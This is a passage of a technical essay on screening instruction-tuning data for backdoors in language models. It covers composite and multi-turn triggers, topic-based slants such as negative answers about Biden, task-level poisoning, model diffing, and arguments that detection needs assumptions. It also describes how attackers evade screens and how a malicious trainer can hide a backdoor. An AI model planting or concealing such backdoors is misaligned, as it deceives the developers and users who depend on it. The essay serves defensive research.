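Without the attacker's incomplete examples, each word alone would score 91 or 10. The incomplete examples reduce these scores by more than half, but not to zero, because a fifth of each word's uses still occur in the full trigger with the target response. For a rare response such as "Sure", a score of 40 is easily enough to find both words.

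When the response is common, a score of 4.5 is just below the threshold of about 4.7 for testing 30,000 words. Ordinary words with real links to the label could also score much higher. In this case, the program has to count pairs of words and record which part of the prompt each word came from.

### The cost of counting pairs

The number of possible word pairs grows with the square of the vocabulary size. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs, or 900 million if it matters which word is in the instruction and which is in the text.

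More tests require a stricter threshold, but this has little effect on the screener. With 900 million pairs, a trigger for "Sure" needs five full uses instead of three to stand out. Computation is the larger problem, because a prompt with 50 different words contains 1,225 pairs, and a million such prompts contain 1.2 billion.

The program can skip most word pairs. A pair can't occur more often than its rarer word, so a screener looking for pairs with at least 20 uses can first drop every word with fewer than 20. For short repeated responses, the program only has to generate pairs from the suspicious response groups and then count those pairs in the rest of the dataset. If each of the 60 prompts in the "Sure" group has 50 different words, the group contains at most about 73,500 pairs.

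Testing the candidates on a model also gets harder, because inserting one word at a time would barely activate Huang and colleagues' backdoor. Raghuram and colleagues suggest inserting pairs and triples of high-scoring words, but they didn't test this. A list of 100 candidate words gives 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, before the program tries different positions.

### Other evidence that composite triggers leave

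If an attacker leaves out the examples that contain only part of the trigger, the backdoor may respond to fragments of it. Raghuram and colleagues trained a model without such examples, using the trigger "Give your honest opinion." On SST-2, "honest opinion" alone activated the backdoor 88% of the time and "Give your honest" 91%, so an insertion test could find the backdoor without the whole phrase.

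Adding incomplete examples makes the backdoor more selective, but it also puts the trigger words in more prompts. In the Emotion dataset, every ordinary example has the same instruction, so comparing each instruction with it would flag all 480 examples with the full trigger, along with 1,440 of the incomplete or misplaced ones. This would be harder in a dataset such as Alpaca, where the instructions vary.

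A trigger with more parts gives the attacker more incomplete combinations to guard against. A trigger with m parts has 2ᵐ − 2 of them, which is two for two parts, six for three and 14 for four. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that preventing every false activation becomes difficult as the number of parts grows.

The attack can also be detected from the response. Huang and colleagues poisoned Alpaca by adding the same sentence, which contained a malicious link, to the end of every target response. A program that counts repeated sentences would find it no matter how the trigger was arranged. GradSentry, the gradient method, also caught every poisoned example when the trigger words were spread over the prompt, probably because it reacts to unusual responses. Composite triggers are hardest to detect when the target is an ordinary label such as "joy".

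### Triggers in separate conversation turns

Conversations give an attacker more places to put the parts of a trigger. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, put one rare word in each of the first two user messages. The model learned to refuse harmless requests when both words were present. At a poison rate of 5%, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time. The researchers also added conversations with only one of the words and a normal reply, which dilutes the association scores as before.

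The responses in this attack stand out because Tong and colleagues used the same twelve-word refusal in every poisoned conversation, about 5,000 in all, or 5% of their data. Exact grouping would put these replies together if the screener raised the ten-word limit suggested earlier. The reviewer would then have to notice that the users had asked harmless questions, because the refusal itself looks normal.

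A trigger can also appear in one of the assistant's earlier replies, as Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) show in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, so a scan has to cover both user and assistant turns.

### Scanning a whole conversation

A program that reads only the last user message would miss any part of the trigger that came earlier. It has to treat each assistant reply as a response and everything before it as the prompt. In pseudocode:

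```
for each conversation:
    seen = empty set
    for each turn:
        if the assistant wrote the turn:
            response = normalise(turn)
            for each pair of items in seen:
                add 1 to count[pair, response]
        for each word in the turn:
            add (speaker, word) to seen
```

The program should also record whether a word came first or last in its turn, since a trigger could be at the start or end of any message. It shouldn't require an exact turn number, because Tong and colleagues found that their backdoor still worked when the trigger words appeared in other turns.

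The number of word pairs rises quickly as a conversation gets longer. A user message with 40 different words contains 780 pairs. Five such messages with no words in common contain 19,900, including pairs that span two messages. Adding four assistant replies of 200 new words each brings the total to 499,500, and the program would have to count all of these pairs before the fifth reply.

The program therefore needs to narrow the search first. It could count pairs only in conversations with a repeated or otherwise suspicious reply, or only among words that already have some association with that reply. Counting still takes much less computation than running a model for every word. Tong and colleagues estimated that cleaning their training conversations with ONION, or with a similar method called BKI, would take about six times as long as the fine-tuning.

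Long conversations also produce misleading associations. "You're welcome" usually comes near the end of a conversation, when many words have already appeared, so almost any word could seem to predict it. Comparing replies only with others at a similar point in the conversation reduces this problem.

The reference data should come from similar conversations too. Zhang and colleagues measured how often various words appear in one round of English conversation (a user message and its reply). "Python" appeared in 3.9% of rounds in WildChat and 1.0% in UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations. A frequency that is normal in one dataset could therefore look suspicious in the other.

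Even a complete scan of this kind would miss triggers that have no fixed words. In *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (Hao, Yang and Lin, 2024), the trigger was a combination of topics in separate user messages, such as drugs and robbery. The model answered a dangerous question on the second topic only if the first had already come up. Two versions of the attack, each using 2,000 poisoned conversations, worked 93–94% of the time on Vicuna-7B. After further training on 20,000 clean examples, both still worked 71–72% of the time.

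A screening program could label the topic of each message and count pairs of topics instead of pairs of words. A set of 100 topics gives 10,000 ordered pairs, far fewer than words would. The program would then look for pairs after which the assistant answers dangerous questions that it refuses elsewhere. In Hao and colleagues' data, a filter for harmful responses would probably find the poisoned conversations sooner, because they all end with an openly harmful answer.

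## Poisoned data with no recurring trigger text

Composite triggers and sentence-structure triggers still leave words that a program can count. But if the trigger is a topic, as in Hao and colleagues' conversations, the poisoned prompts can look like any other prompts about that topic.

### A subject as the trigger

In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) made a model write negatively about Joe Biden whenever a user asked about him. Each poisoned example paired an ordinary request, such as "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan," with a subtly negative answer. The fine-tuned model behaved as if the user had also asked it to describe Biden negatively. Yan and colleagues call this instruction a virtual prompt, and it appears nowhere in the training data.

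They put 520 such examples into Alpaca's 52,002 examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The share of negative answers to new questions about Biden rose from 0% to 44.5%, while for Kamala Harris it reached only 1.5%. With 52 poisoned examples, the share for Biden was still 40%.

Another version made the model write Python code with an added line that prints "pwned!". The line appeared in 39.6% of answers to Python test problems and 3.0% of answers to Java questions. This version is easy to screen for because every poisoned response contains the same line.

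The answers about Biden share no such line, but the poisoned examples repeat his name. Only seven of Alpaca's original instructions mention Biden, so 52 more would make the name about eight times as common. BMC, Wang and colleagues' search for repeated text, removed what seems to be the version with 520 examples, probably because the name recurs. With 52 examples, the name would fall below BMC's threshold.

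A name that becomes more common is weak evidence of poisoning, since an election would have the same effect. The screener could also have a model label each answer as negative or not, then calculate an association score between each subject and negative answers. For example, if 23 of 59 prompts about Biden have clearly negative answers, compared with 10% for politicians in general, the z-score is about 7.4.

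However, some people attract criticism even without poisoning. The unpoisoned Alpaca model wrote negatively about Donald Trump 35.5% of the time. A clean dataset with 59 prompts about him and the same rate of negative responses would give a z-score of about 6.5, which is hard to tell apart from the score for the planted slant.

### What a quality filter caught

Yan and colleagues expected the poisoned answers to be worse than clean ones, because they partly follow an instruction the user never gave. They had ChatGPT rate every pair in the dataset and discarded those that scored below a threshold from earlier work on data quality. The table gives results for seven attacks, each with 520 poisoned examples. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published rates and dataset sizes.

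| What the attack taught | Poison rate after filtering | Poisoned examples left |
|---|---|---|
| Negative answers about OpenAI | 0.03% | 3 |
| The extra line of Python | 0.07% | 6 |
| Positive answers about OpenAI | 0.13% | 12 |
| Negative answers about Biden | 0.15% | 14 |
| Negative answers about abortion | 0.70% | 64 |
| Positive answers about abortion | 0.90% | 83 |
| Positive answers about Biden | 1.14% | 106 |

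On a model fine-tuned on the filtered data, the first four attacks had about as little effect as on a clean model. The other three became weaker but still worked.

The filter also discarded about 82% of the clean examples. Deleting the same number of examples at random would have left about 92 poisoned ones, so the filter did worse than chance at removing positive answers about Biden. The poison rate went up here, although Yan and colleagues describe the filter as greatly reducing it. A favourable answer about Biden is probably a good answer by ordinary standards, and the unpoisoned model already gave one 82.5% of the time.

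Searching for unusual examples can fail for the same reason. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a topic-based attack that extracts private training data, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones from a mathematics dataset. The poisoned examples were well written, harmless and on topic, and most of the filters tested found none of them. The best filter had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means that a filter catches all the poison and flags nothing else.

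### Poisoning a whole task

An attacker can also target every prompt for a certain kind of task, which is called task-level poisoning. For example, the model might mention Guatemala in most of the short poems it writes, whatever subject the user asks for. There is no trigger text to find because the task itself activates the behaviour.

In *Localize-and-Detect* (October 2026), Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea describe an audit for such attacks. They fine-tuned 216 poisoned models, half from Llama-3.1-8B and half from Qwen2.5-7B. Each model's training data had 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks, plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples from another task. The poisoned responses for a given model all contained the same item (such as a name), the same sentence, or different members of one category, such as countries in Central America.

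The audit compares the model before and after fine-tuning and doesn't use the training data. It first looks for the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. The original model writes up to 64 tokens in reply to each test prompt, and both models then predict every token of that text. If p and q are their predictions at one position, the difference between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

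D = ½ · KL(p ‖ m) + ½ · KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p · log(p/m) over all tokens in the vocabulary. D is 0 if the models make the same prediction and grows as their predictions diverge. The audit averages D over each of 141 candidate tasks and keeps the top three.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model too, so the audit then samples 90 replies from each model for each of the three tasks. It reports poisoning if any word, or sequence of up to six words, appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's replies but in none of the original model's.

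The audit identified the right task for 56 of the 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models. In many of the misses, the attack had barely worked. The audit identified the right task for 45 of the 53 Llama models in which the planted content appeared in at least 60% of replies to the target task. It flagged one of 30 clean models, because "make sure" kept recurring in that model's summaries of dialogues. The first step is needed to keep false alarms low, since Sun and colleagues flagged 21 of the 30 clean models when they skipped it and searched the replies for all 141 tasks.

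The audit depends on its task list including the task the attack targets. When Sun and colleagues removed that task from the list, 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models passed as clean. The audit also needs the planted content to recur in the same words, which is less likely when an attack uses a whole category.

The first step also works for subject triggers. Sun and colleagues tested it on virtual prompt attacks with 14 candidate groups of prompts. It ranked the attacker's subject first for six of seven poisoned models and for none of eight clean ones.

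Someone who has the training data could search for the planted content directly by scoring how strongly each word in the responses is associated with the prompt's task. If dozens of poems on unrelated subjects mention Guatemala, the word would score high for poem-writing even if the prompts have no words in common. Sun and colleagues didn't test this method, and it would have trouble if the planted content were a category of names, each appearing only a few times.

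*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) showed that the length of a prompt can act as a trigger, which leaves no trigger text to count. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that some poisoned datasets survived all 11 data-level defences it tested.

### Why a trigger can look like an ordinary pattern

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that detecting backdoors is impossible in general without assumptions about the data or the attack. They define a feature as any rule that returns 1 for inputs with a certain property and 0 for the rest, so "contains cat ears" and "contains the trigger" are both features. A model learns both in the same way, from examples where the feature and the answer occur together.

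To illustrate this, they pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and kept the correct label "cat". When they then added a hat to a photo of something else, the trained model tended to label it "cat". But people photograph cats in hats, so an unpoisoned collection could contain much the same images. A program that is given only the images has to treat both collections alike, so it will either miss the attack or reject good data.

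Some features act as triggers even though no attacker planted them. A small picture of a tennis ball, added to another photo, can make an ordinary ImageNet model label that photo "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that image models trained on clean data have natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor. In text, the word "powerful" had a similar effect on Raghuram and colleagues' film-review model.

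Every screen therefore relies on some assumption, and fails when that assumption is false.

| Screen | What it assumes | Where the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping responses | Poisoned examples share a response that unrelated prompts rarely have | Differently worded answers about Biden |
| Scanning for repeated text | The trigger is text that recurs more than it would in clean data | Task-level poisoning |
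| Association scores | The trigger predicts a response better than harmless words do | Film reviews, where "powerful" also predicts "positive" |
| Clustering activations or gradients | Poisoned examples form a group separate from clean ones | AG News, where activation clustering flagged mostly clean articles |
| Rating quality | Poisoned responses are worse answers | Favourable answers about Biden |

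Some methods can guarantee that no attack below a certain size will work. According to Khaddaj and colleagues, these methods assume that a model can do well using only patterns that appear in more examples than an attacker can plant. This assumption is unrealistic for many datasets, because models also learn useful things from rare examples.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average score on examples with a feature when k such examples are in its training set. The strength of the feature is

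s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor, so they see no reason for a screen to flag the trigger first.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 by training 100,000 small models for each experiment, each on a random subset of the data, to estimate how each example affects the others. They then removed the examples that seemed to support the strongest feature. Across eight attacks, this raised accuracy on images with the trigger from between 11% and 76% to 83–85%, about the same as on clean images. Fine-tuning a large language model 100,000 times would be too expensive to be practical. The assumption also failed at first in one experiment, because there was so much poisoned data that adding one more example made no difference.

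### How far the argument reaches

The argument rules out a screen that works without assumptions, but some assumptions about instruction data are very safe. Khaddaj and colleagues base their case on images, where researchers have almost no formal description of clean data. People know much more about how prompts and answers fit together. For example, "Sure" is not a full answer to a request for step-by-step instructions, and fifty unrelated users would not all end such requests with "xylophone". A screener can use this knowledge even though it isn't in the dataset.

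The argument is stronger when the planted pattern is plausible. Xu and colleagues put a fluent instruction before 69 positive film reviews. An honest contributor who wrote that instruction and happened to collect only positive reviews would have produced the same data, so no analysis of the text could show whether it was poisoned.

A developer may not need to know whether an attacker or a sincere critic wrote fifty-two hostile answers about a politician. The answers have the same effect on the model either way, and the developer may want to correct the slant in both cases.

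Yan and colleagues added neutral answers about Biden to data with 260 poisoned examples. The share of negative answers fell from 44.5% to 21.5% with 260 neutral examples and to 13.0% with 520. They note that nobody can do this for every controversial subject. Deleting every strong pattern isn't practical either, because many are worth learning.

### Records, rewriting and model comparison

As with repeated phrases, records of who supplied each example can separate cases that look identical in the text. For example, 52 negative answers about Biden could come from one new contributor or from forty people. Developers have to keep these records from the start, because training destroys the explicit link between data and behaviour. *DebugLM* (2026) notes that methods for tracing behaviour back to training examples become unstable when a model is trained in several stages. It proposes training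 the model to associate tags with its data sources.

No published work seems to measure how many backdoors such records would catch. An attacker can also open several accounts. Scoring contributors by their influence on the model may not solve this, since *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) points out that research on such scores rarely considers participants who manipulate them.

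Rewriting the training data can weaken a backdoor without first identifying the poisoned examples. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, had a language model rewrite every training example, with three similar harmless texts as a guide. Across five backdoors and four models, the average attack success rate fell from 74.6% to 30.7%.

The poison in these tests was also unusually easy to target. Halloran and Bhatt told the rewriting model that an attacker had added harmful content and asked it to remove the malicious intent. A model given the same instruction would presumably leave "Sure" and correct clean-label responses unchanged.

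Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning (model diffing) can reveal what it learned even if the data looks normal. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model bring up whales when the user asked about classical music, and another made it criticise Elon Musk whenever he came up. Their best method subtracts the old weights from the new ones and translates the strongest changes into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, the top ten words included one that described the hidden behaviour, such as "whale".

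Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for, but a real auditor would not. "Whale" would stand out in a list of common words, but "broken" might not. Their classical-music set also contained many poisoned examples, with 500 of its 2,375 training examples showing the hidden behaviour. Fifty such examples in a large dataset might change the weights too little to stand out from everything else the model learned.

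They also found ways to hide a backdoor from each kind of comparison, but all of these require control over training, which a contractor who only supplies examples does not have. The theoretical result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) requires the same control. It shows that a malicious trainer can make a backdoored model look exactly like an honestly trained one.
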